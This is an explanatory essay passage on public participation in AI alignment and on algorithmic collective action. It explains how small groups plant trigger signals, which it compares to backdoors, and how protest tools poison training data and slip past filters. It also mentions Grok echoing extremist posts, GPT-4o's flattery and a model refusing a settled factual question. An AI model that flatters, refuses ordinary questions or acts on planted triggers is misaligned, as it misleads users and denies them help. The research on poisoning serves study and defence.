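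The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. They matched that number because they hadn't adapted the training software and worried that a very different constitution might cause problems. This meant a statement needed a GAC of at least 0.723, or roughly 85 per cent support in both groups.

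*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, since the larger group couldn't pass a statement that the smaller one disliked. But the method protects only groups that the software detects. Blind people, for example, would probably be scattered across both groups and unable to block a statement. The participants did adopt a principle about making answers accessible to people with disabilities, though the procedure didn't require it.

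Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI system chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices provided the reward signal. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed.

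### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. It mostly described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

The two models were equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, while Anthropic's scored 72.4 and 85.2. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness, where it would win about 53 comparisons in 100.

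The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't give enough information to answer it. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. It was also more likely to discuss controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

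Neither model's political opinions leaned further left or right than the other's. The public's model matched the views of every political group less closely, by two to three percentage points, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. If the public asks for an impartial model, the result may therefore match the public's own opinions less closely.

This is some of the best available evidence that a group can change a model's values on purpose. Bias fell in all nine categories even though only some of the principles concerned particular groups of people, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency. The evidence is limited because the team compared only one trained model of each kind and had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated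 how far such models follow a specific principle.

The public's constitution was an experiment and did not replace Anthropic's own, but Anthropic did adopt one idea from it. According to the company's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

### OpenAI's survey of answers

OpenAI asked the public about answers instead of principles. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), and the main study followed that August.

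For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. About a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. One prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, is a request for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

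OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants', so the participants did not have to read the document. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

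The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, as its list of limitations suggests, random choices would have produced 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that earlier training rather than the Spec.

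OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that made the ranking model agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want ChatGPT to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read responses from a million people.

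OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and rejecting others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes one adopted change. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of individual targeting at scale. It agreed in principle with the large share of participants who supported erotica for consenting adults, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) was still describing progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults.

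The participants thus mostly affected the details of a document they already largely agreed with. Unlike Huang's team, OpenAI did not train and compare two models, so we can't tell from the study whether the participants' input changed how ChatGPT behaves.

### Who wrote the documents of 2026

The public had little part in writing Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, and Anthropic's announcement describes no vote or survey. The document replaces an earlier list of principles with long explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions of the document. Willison (2026),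 a software developer who writes about AI, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

The new format may be partly responsible. People can easily vote on a sentence like "The AI should protect free speech", but the new constitution is an argument of more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which a thousand strangers can't easily write together. They could still vote on its main choices, such as ranking human oversight of Claude above Claude's own ethics. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, has asked which outsiders might shape the document and what it will mean for the average person.

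Anthropic has since collected opinions on a far larger scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. Anthropic promises on its research team's web page, *Societal Impacts*, to use such findings to change Claude's behaviour. But the interviewer asked people about their hopes and fears about AI and did not ask them to choose rules for Claude. Anthropic also invited its own users, so the results leave out everyone who avoids AI or can't afford it. Huang's 1,002 participants may be a better guide to what the public thinks than these 81,000 volunteers.

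OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 has a somewhat stronger connection to the public, because the company had already revised the document in response to the 2025 survey. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". The October revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that smarter models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, which makes any influence from the survey hard to trace. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets its boundaries, and developers and users make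 choices within them.

### Musk's call for "divisive facts"

A developer can also ask for public input without trying to make the process representative. On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to train Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He said he meant things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Around the same time he said he wanted Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result.

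Thousands of people replied. Journalists found Holocaust denial, conspiracy theories and racist pseudoscience among the answers, along with ordinary political complaints. Anyone with an X account could reply, but Musk's followers were the most likely to see the request, and its wording invited one kind of reply. There was no announced rule for choosing among the answers or checking whether they were true. Musk also asked for divisive statements, unlike Huang's procedure, which looked for statements that opposing groups could agree on.

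xAI has not said publicly which replies it used, if any. Some people saw a result a little over two weeks later, when Grok began praising Hitler on X. But xAI blamed a software update that had added old instructions to the ones Grok received, which for about 16 hours made it echo extremist posts by other users. If that account is right, the underlying model had not changed, and the episode provides no evidence that the "divisive facts" affected Grok's values.

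### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 users organised a campaign that OpenAI had not invited. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August, most ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed the company that spring. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

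In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Lai (2026) examined what the protesters wanted. The study collected all 1,482 public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August, excluding advertisements and duplicates. Two researchers read each post and coded it for ten themes.

About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today," and another said of a chatbot persona called Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work, and one of these called it a partner in a creative business. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of the ten themes.

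Lai also tested whether people who felt that OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about losing a choice and about rights, consent or having a voice. Rights language appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9 per cent of the others. Among posts with strong words such as "forced", the figure was 51.6 per cent. Language about grief and friendship showed no such clear pattern.

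The paper's conclusion that the removal of choice was a "key catalyst" in turning private complaints into a collective protest is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. The 51.6 per cent comes from only 31 posts. A complaint about losing a choice is also so close in meaning to a demand for choice that the two would tend to appear together whatever had caused the protest. As Lai acknowledges, the posts came from just 381 accounts, whose owners may not resemble other users and were writing for an audience.

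The campaign kept GPT-4o available for six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. A petition to keep it gathered about 22,000 signatures, but OpenAI still retired it.

OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1 per cent represented. If the base was at least the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, at least half a million people were still choosing GPT-4o, over 20 times as many as signed the petition. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, about 2 per cent of those with access were choosing GPT-4o each day. That is still a small minority, though some people who liked the model may never have changed the default setting.

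A petition can't show how many people disagree with it or don't care, so 22,000 signatures are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's users as a whole wanted. They are better evidence that some people cared a great deal. OpenAI's usage figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts someone who slightly preferred GPT-4o's jokes the same as someone who felt they were losing a friend.

The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on other models. OpenAI says that feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small, self-selected group may therefore have changed the manner of models that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI reduced this problem by making some of the warmth optional, with settings such as a "Friendly" style. Optional settings work well for tone but help less with values that affect other people, such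 as whether a model will write propaganda.

### Who chooses the question

One objection to formal processes is that the developer chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Huang's moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't report anything. But whether an AI model should report its users is a serious question about values, and it became a practical one once companies gave models access to email. OpenAI selected the prompts in its study and wrote most of the answers, so participants couldn't raise a subject the company had overlooked. OpenAI also warned that public input was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

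A developer can easily ignore the public input it asks for. OpenAI overruled many of its participants on tailored political content. Anthropic showed in 2023 that ordinary Americans could write a workable constitution, then relied on its own staff and invited experts for the next one. A company may find a crowd of angry subscribers harder to disregard than a thousand survey participants. Supporters of #keep4o got a concession within days without taking part in a survey.

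Defenders of formal processes can reply that OpenAI was sometimes right to refuse. Its participants considered each prompt in isolation. Someone may reasonably approve of a persuasive letter to a single voter, but the company has to consider a campaign that orders ten million of them. Because OpenAI disclosed the disagreement, outsiders can also judge its reasons. Both teams released their data, and Huang's also released the code for choosing the statements, so anyone who dislikes the 0.723 threshold can try another. The replies to Musk's post were public too, but nobody outside xAI can check what the company did with them.

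The #keep4o campaign is also weaker evidence for informal pressure than it appears, because its supporters had no more power than a survey panel to stop OpenAI from retiring the model for good. Developers make the final decision whether public input is formal or informal, but a formal process at least lets people see when developers depart from what the public asked for.

This reply justifies the existing experiments as research, but those experiments don't give the public much control. Some improvements would be easy. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants whether its final proposals reflected their views, and it could have sent the new wording back to the same 1,000 people. A developer could also promise in advance to explain every refusal, or let an independent body choose the questions. Huang's team suggests letting participants discuss the issues with each other and see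 examples of how a model behaves before they vote.

Representative samples can also miss the people most affected by a decision, and better questions wouldn't solve this. A random sample of 1,002 American adults would have only about a one per cent chance of including any of the 3,000 people who live in a valley threatened by a dam. The residents know the most about the dam and have the most to lose, so it seems wrong for their view to count for so little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the people a technology harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. Their method can allow for this because the organisers must define the relevant public at the start. For questions about the dam, the organisers could recruit half the participants from the valley and half from the city. The developer would still need a fair way to decide how many places the valley should get, and the residents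 would have good reason to organise to influence that decision.

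## How large must a group be?

The fewer people it takes to change a model, the more reason there is for both hope and worry. If twenty residents of the valley could change what a chatbot tells everyone about the dam, people with little money or influence could make themselves heard. But twenty people paid by the dam's builder could do the same, and either group would outweigh everyone else.

Most of the mathematical work on this question builds on *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, by Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023). Their main results concern classifiers, which are models that give each input a label from a fixed list. They found that a group supplying far less than one per cent of the data can sometimes control what a classifier does, but only under particular conditions.

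### Planting a signal

A freelancing website might use a classifier to label each résumé with an occupation. Some users agree to add an unusual character to their résumés and to label them "software developer", whatever their occupation. They hope the classifier will learn to associate the character with "software developer", so that anyone who adds it later gets that label. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

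The group's share of the people in the training data is α. The signal is the change members make, which here is the added character. The share of other people's data that already contains the signal is ξ, so a rare signal has a low ξ.

The last quantity, Δ, is the strength of the competing pattern. It measures how much more often other people's résumés that contain the signal have their most common label than the label the group wants, taken for whichever résumé makes the gap largest. Δ is 0 if the group's label is already the most common, and 1 if such a résumé always has the same other label.

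Success, S(α), is the probability that the classifier gives the group's label to a randomly chosen résumé after the signal is added to it.

### The bound

Suppose the website has an ideal learner, which knows exactly how often each possible résumé occurs with each label in the training data and always picks the most common label. Training then works like a separate vote on every possible résumé. Take one résumé *x* that contains the signal. Let *P\**(*x*) be how often it occurs among the members' altered résumés, and *P*₀(*x*) how often it occurs among everyone else's. The members win the vote on *x* if

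α · *P\**(*x*) > (1 − α) · Δ · *P*₀(*x*)

The left side is the members' votes for their label. The right side is the largest lead another label can have among everyone else.

On any résumé where the members lose, *P\**(*x*) is therefore at most ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · *P*₀(*x*). Adding up *P\**(*x*) over all the résumés where they lose gives their overall failure rate, because the members are otherwise a random sample of the website's users. Adding up *P*₀(*x*) over the same résumés gives at most ξ. The failure rate is thus at most ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ, which means that

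S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

For example, suppose the website has a million users, 10,000 of whom (1 per cent) belong to the group, and that Δ is 1. If 990 of the other 990,000 résumés (0.1 per cent) contain the signal, each cancels out at most one member's résumé, so the group fails at most 990 times in 10,000 and succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If 9,900 of the other résumés (1 per cent) contain the signal, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1 per cent.

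Rearranging the formula gives the share of users that is enough to guarantee success 90 per cent of the time when Δ is 1:

| Other people's data containing the signal | Group share that guarantees 90 per cent success |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

These are guaranteed minimums, so a group may do much better. A group with a guarantee of 1 per cent could still succeed most of the time if the other résumés with the signal happened to be unlike its own. If nobody else uses the signal, the formula guarantees complete success for a group of any size, even one person. That result depends on the ideal learner, which retains and uses every example. A real model usually needs repeated examples of a pattern to learn it.

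The bound also assumes that members choose their own labels, which people often can't do. Members who can change only their text have a weaker strategy, in which those who already have the desired label add the signal and the rest leave their résumés alone. The guarantee for an ideal learner is then 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(*p*α)) · ξ, where *p* is the lowest probability of the desired label for any résumé. If *p* is 10 per cent, the guaranteed success rate for the group in the example falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

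### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a real freelancing platform. They further trained DistilBERT, a small language model that had already learned general English, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. Before training, they simulated a group by inserting a small dash, which nobody else used, after every 20 words in its members' résumés. They then put the dash into the résumés left out of training and recorded the model's predictions. They trained the model more than 2,000 times, varying the group's size and other conditions.

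When members could change both text and labels, the group controlled the model's predictions almost perfectly by altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 per cent of the training data. This worked whether the target label was database administrator, web developer or software developer.

Changing only the text took many more people. About 10 per cent of those who already had the target label had to take part, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset, depending on how common the label was. Even then, the model added the desired skill to its list but did not reliably rank it first. The theory attributes this to a low *p*. The researchers tested that explanation by replacing some training labels with random ones, which raised *p*, and the group's control over the top prediction increased sharply. A group therefore has more power where the rest of the data links text to labels less clearly.

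The conditions strongly favoured the group. Every document in the training set was a résumé, the model trained on each one five times, and nobody removed the ones with a strange dash after every 20 words. A company looking for such patterns could probably have found this one easily.

Security researchers would call the planted association a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Hardt and colleagues reject the comparison to an attack because they see the members as people legitimately pursuing their own interests. But if a dash leads an employer to hire someone wrongly labelled a software developer, the employer and the honest applicants who lost the job have been misled. The text-only strategy is easier to defend because its members really do have the skill, although someone without it could add the dash later and benefit too.

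### The playlist experiment

Music fans can pursue a similar aim without giving false information. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add a little-known artist's new song to one of their own playlists. A recommender trained on those playlists might then suggest the song to other people. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on 980,000 US playlists that Spotify had released. The simulated groups controlled as few as 10 playlists and as many as 20,000.

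The effect depended heavily on where the fans put the song. The recommender learns which songs usually follow which others and suggests only the few that fit best, so it never recommends a song that is only a slightly good fit everywhere. Fans can insert the new song directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that song, so a single example may be enough for the model to learn that the new song follows it. A rare signal helps a group of freelancers for the same reason. Alternatively, many fans can insert the new song just before the same popular song, which concentrates their effort on one musical context.

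Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured "amplification", the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists the fans had altered. When fans altered 0.02 per cent of the playlists, or about 200, the rare-song strategy produced an average amplification of nearly 23. Placing the song at random produced no amplification at this size. At its best, the rare-song strategy got a song about 40 times as many recommendations as an ordinary song that appeared in the same number of playlists.

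By these figures, two hundred fans got the song recommended for about 0.5 per cent of test playlists, which could matter a great deal to an unknown musician but would hardly be noticeable to anyone else. Larger groups did better with the popular-song strategy. When the group's playlists made up 2 per cent of the total, the strategy's amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly one playlist in five.

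Fans need to know which songs are rare but can't see the company's data, so the researchers used the play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1 per cent of the playlists achieved over 85 per cent of the amplification it would have had with full information, and a group with 0.1 per cent achieved about half.

Other listeners and artists lost little. Even when fans controlled more than 3 per cent of playlists, the song they promoted replaced one that suited the listener in fewer than 15 per cent of cases, and no artist lost much more than the others. The existing system already favoured a minority of artists, giving 10 per cent of them 80 per cent of its recommendations. But a star's fans could use the same strategies, as could one person with thousands of playlists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge both risks. If every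 artist's fans did this, the artists with the most fans would presumably receive the most recommendations again.

### The learning algorithm

These results depend on how the company trains its model. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) points out that real classifiers seldom behave like the ideal learner, and finds that a group's success and effective size depend heavily on the algorithm. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Human Aspects of Machine Learning*, a larger collective doesn't always have a larger effect on algorithms that try to treat different groups of people fairly. A group can also benefit from an algorithm's existing biases.

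The theory can allow for an imperfect learner by adding a term, ε, for how far the model is from the ideal one. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in 2024, but the formula for an ideal learner did not change. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the maximum failure rate when Δ is 1 is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). With an ε of 0.25, the guarantee of 90 per cent in the earlier example becomes 80 per cent. Worse learners were also harder to steer in the experiments, where both the résumé and the playlist strategies became less effective when the researchers stopped training early.

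Random noise that a company may add during training to protect privacy can also weaken a group's influence, as Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. More fundamentally, planting a signal works only if the company trains a model on the group's data. Users rarely control whether it does, as Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) observe in *Test-Time Collective Action*.

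Users also cannot look up ξ and Δ, which describe other people's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members of a collective can estimate such quantities by pooling their own data before they change it. Members want to know their chances of success in advance because altering data may expose them to penalties.

The precision of these estimates depends on the number of members, not their share of the platform. The inequality that Gauthier and colleagues use gives a margin of error of √(log(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of members and *δ* is the accepted risk of being wrong. If *δ* is 5 per cent, 100 members can estimate a proportion to within about 12 percentage points, and 10,000 members to within about 1.2. The inequality overstates the error for very rare signals, but 100 people would still struggle to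 tell whether a signal occurs in 0.1 or 1 per cent of other people's data, and that difference determines whether a group with 1 per cent of users can rely on success.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, because the same share of users is more people and therefore gives better estimates. The statistical reasoning is correct, but organisers also have to recruit more people. One per cent of a website with 10,000 users is 100 people, who might all know each other, while one per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 was five million.

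In their analysis, each version of the signal has its own resistance, which depends on how often it occurs in the members' altered data and how strongly other people's data supports a different label. As a group grows, it overcomes the resistance of one version after another, so its success rises in steps. Organisers who see no effect from their first thousand members may still see one after adding another thousand.

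### Rival groups

A successful group is likely to attract imitators and opponents. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* describes two groups that planted signals in the résumé data at once, each using a different character and aiming for a different label. Although their aims did not obviously conflict, a group that succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time alone could succeed only about 25 per cent of the time when the other was active.

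The groups hurt each other because the software that splits text into tokens converted their two chosen characters, neither of which appeared in anyone else's résumé, into the same token. The model therefore received one signal with two conflicting meanings. When the researchers repeated the test with two characters that occasionally appeared in other résumés, the groups no longer hurt each other, and at low participation they even helped each other. The basic theory recommends the rarest possible signal, but in this test the rarest characters caused the conflict.

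*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to any number of groups. For an ideal learner, it subtracts a second penalty from a group's guarantee. This penalty is the overlap between the groups' signals multiplied by the combined size of the groups with different targets, relative to this group's size. The overlap is the largest share of any other group's altered data that contains this group's signal.

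Suppose two groups each have 1 per cent of users and want different labels, while 0.1 per cent of ordinary data contains the first group's signal. With no overlap, the first group is guaranteed at least 90 per cent success. If half of the rival's altered résumés also contain the first group's signal, the guarantee falls to 40 per cent. With complete overlap, as with the identical tokens, there is no guarantee. A larger rival lowers the guarantee more. If it has 3 per cent of users, an overlap of 30 per cent reduces the guarantee almost to zero. Groups that want the same label don't lower each other's guarantee, however much their signals overlap.

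A group therefore needs to know what others are doing. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) derived guarantees that a group can calculate from limited information about its rivals. A group that knows nothing about them has to assume the worst, but even some combined figures on their plans allow a better guarantee. The guarantees held in tests on classifiers trained on altered data, including US Census data. Groups with compatible aims thus have good reason to talk to each other, while opponents have an equally good reason to keep their signals secret.

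Groups with opposing goals can interfere with each other in recommender systems too. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* also reports simulations with groups of 10, 20 and 50 people in a MovieLens dataset of 100,000 film ratings. Each group either promoted ten films by giving them the highest rating or demoted ten by giving them the lowest. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting different films. When one promoted and the other demoted, both did worse, even though the researchers had built the groups around people with very different tastes. A group's size mattered much more than how similar its members were.

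### Members who make mistakes

Most of this work assumes that every member follows the plan exactly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members getting the instructions wrong. The training set had 20,000 résumés, and members were supposed to insert an opening curly bracket every 20 words. Some used another character, others put the right one in arbitrary places, and in some tests the members who made mistakes also chose a random label. The researchers varied the share of members who made mistakes from none to half.

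With 0.5 per cent of users taking part, mistakes in both character and label reduced the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 60 per cent. Mistakes in the text alone did much less harm. Putting the right character in the wrong place did less harm than using the wrong character. Larger groups usually succeeded despite the errors.

In one comparison, a group with 0.25 per cent of users and a 10 per cent error rate did better than a group twice as large with a 40 per cent error rate. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, the smaller group had about 45 members who followed the plan and 5 who didn't, while the larger had 60 who did and 40 who didn't. The larger group did worse even though it had more members who followed the plan, so the members who didn't must have undermined the group's effort.

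Karan and colleagues treat members who make mistakes as a second group. If that group's data resembles the signal but has different labels, it reduces the campaign's success in the same way a rival group would. An infiltrator could therefore weaken a campaign by joining it and supplying the right signal with the wrong label.

Organisers who can recruit more people only by accepting careless ones may therefore do better with a small, disciplined group. That favours groups that are already somewhat organised, such as fan clubs with experienced leaders or a company's marketing department. A marketing department can also use software to make every change identically, while volunteers have to read and follow instructions. So even though a small group is sometimes enough, the people with the least power may not be the ones best able to organise one.

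### Associations and values

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers and recommenders. The language model in the résumé experiments was tiny by the standards of 2026, and it chose from a short list of labels. A chatbot writes whole answers and learns from many kinds of data in several stages. Karan's team didn't test larger models but expects them to show similar conflicts between groups, partly because other research suggests that more complex models are easier to influence with a little data. The experiments also measured planted associations, such as between a dash and a job title or between one song and the next, and none tested whether a group could change a model's values.

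Hardt and colleagues prove one result that would in principle cover values. If a group could see the model after every training step and supply new data each time, it could steer the model's weights to almost any target, as long as the rest of the data never pulled too strongly the other way. But a group with 1 per cent of the data would have to pull 99 times as hard as the average of everyone else's data just to cancel it out. Ordinary chatbot users also cannot watch the weights change during training or respond at each step.

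Hardt and colleagues also consider a group that wants a classifier to ignore a piece of information, such as a person's sex, which they call erasing a signal. For an ideal learner, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 2 · ((1 − α)/α) · τ, where τ is, roughly, how much the probabilities of the labels change on average when the information is left out. If they change by five percentage points, half of all users would have to take part to guarantee 90 per cent success. A general change like this is closer to a change in values than a planted association is, and it needs a far larger group because the pattern it opposes is present throughout everyone's data.

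Changing a value would probably be harder for the same reason. Suppose the valley's residents want a model to give displaced families more weight in every question about dams, mines and motorways. They can't rely on a rare signal, because people often ask and write about these things in ordinary words. If the residents' data covers the same questions as everyone else's and differs only in the answers, *P\**(*x*) and *P*₀(*x*) are equal, and the condition for winning a vote becomes α > (1 − α) · Δ. If everyone else agrees on the opposite answer, Δ is 1 and the residents would need more than half of the data. If other people are split 60 to 40 against them, they would need more than a sixth, and if the split is 51 to 49, about 2 per cent.

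These numbers are only a rough guide, because a chatbot doesn't simply adopt the most common answer. Still, a small group can probably override a large majority mainly on topics where the majority has supplied little data. The residents might well be able to teach a model something about their own valley, which hardly anyone else writes about. They would need many more supporters, or a public already almost evenly divided, to change how the model weighs families against cheap electricity everywhere.

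## What protest poisoning has achieved so far

A model's general skills, like its values, come from data supplied by a great many people, so a campaign to damage those skills has to compete with a lot of good data. Poison Fountain is trying to do this by supplying faulty text and code. When it launched, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it remained to be seen how many websites would adopt it and whether AI companies could easily filter out its output. Zhang and colleagues have since partly answered both questions by tracing the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine, towards the datasets that developers train on.

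### From web pages to training sets

Few people seem to take part. Only 4.6 per cent of the actions against AI that Zhang's team found on Reddit involved data poisoning. The team also read full threads about nine tools of various kinds, including Glaze and Nightshade. People announced a new release in 108 of these threads and claimed to have deployed a tool in 57. On Poison Fountain's own forum, 39.5 per cent of threads contained a claim that the tool works, and 16.3 per cent contained some scepticism. Members had little way to check those claims, since AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect.

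Common Crawl, the public web archive, publishes what it stores. Zhang's team gathered 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that people had publicly identified as serving generated material. Common Crawl saved 564 different documents of this kind from three of them between January and June 2026: 495 from the maze run by Nepenthes's developer, 55 from a tarpit a blogger built, and 14 from Poison Fountain. It also held 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which the team counted separately because nobody had mentioned those sites on Reddit.

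The tools' developers run all of these sites. One of the eight addresses belonged to someone else who had set up Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. So the developers got their own material into the archive, but there is no sign yet that their supporters have.

Poison Fountain's material is also less consistently defective than its description suggests. Zhang's team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three researchers checked 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5 per cent of the code samples and 69.6 per cent of the texts. Most of the defective samples contained broken logic, and others misused real programming tools or stated false facts. The researchers found nothing wrong with the remaining third, which would presumably be as useful for training a model as any other data.

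Developers filter the data they collect, but in one test the filters for code did almost nothing to stop Poison Fountain. The curation pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open coding model, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. About 65 per cent of the checked samples that passed were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline checks a program's form but not whether it does what it should. However, StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers. The test therefore shows what would happen if someone also put the code in a repository, as the team assumed.

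Text filters gave much more varied results. The team tried the filters used to build three public training sets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table shows the percentage of documents each kept.

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes pages imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
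| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

C4's filters kept Poison Fountain's text over three times as often as ordinary web pages, partly because most of the ordinary pages weren't in English. FineWeb's filters removed 87 per cent of it, but they also removed nearly all of the real technical documentation, which Poison Fountain mostly imitates. They were evidently reacting to the format rather than the errors. AI companies keep their own pipelines private, and these may be stricter. For example, a company can run a program to check that it works, which none of the four public pipelines does.

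The team also searched FineWeb itself for the material. The released version uses web crawls that end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three sites with stored material, only the Nepenthes maze could have contributed anything. The team searched two of the crawls, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze, which includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". One page among 443 million is very unlikely to make a model noticeably worse.

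Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so they can't say how it would affect one.

### The 250-document experiment

A few hundred poisoned documents can change a model under the right conditions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, as is usual, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

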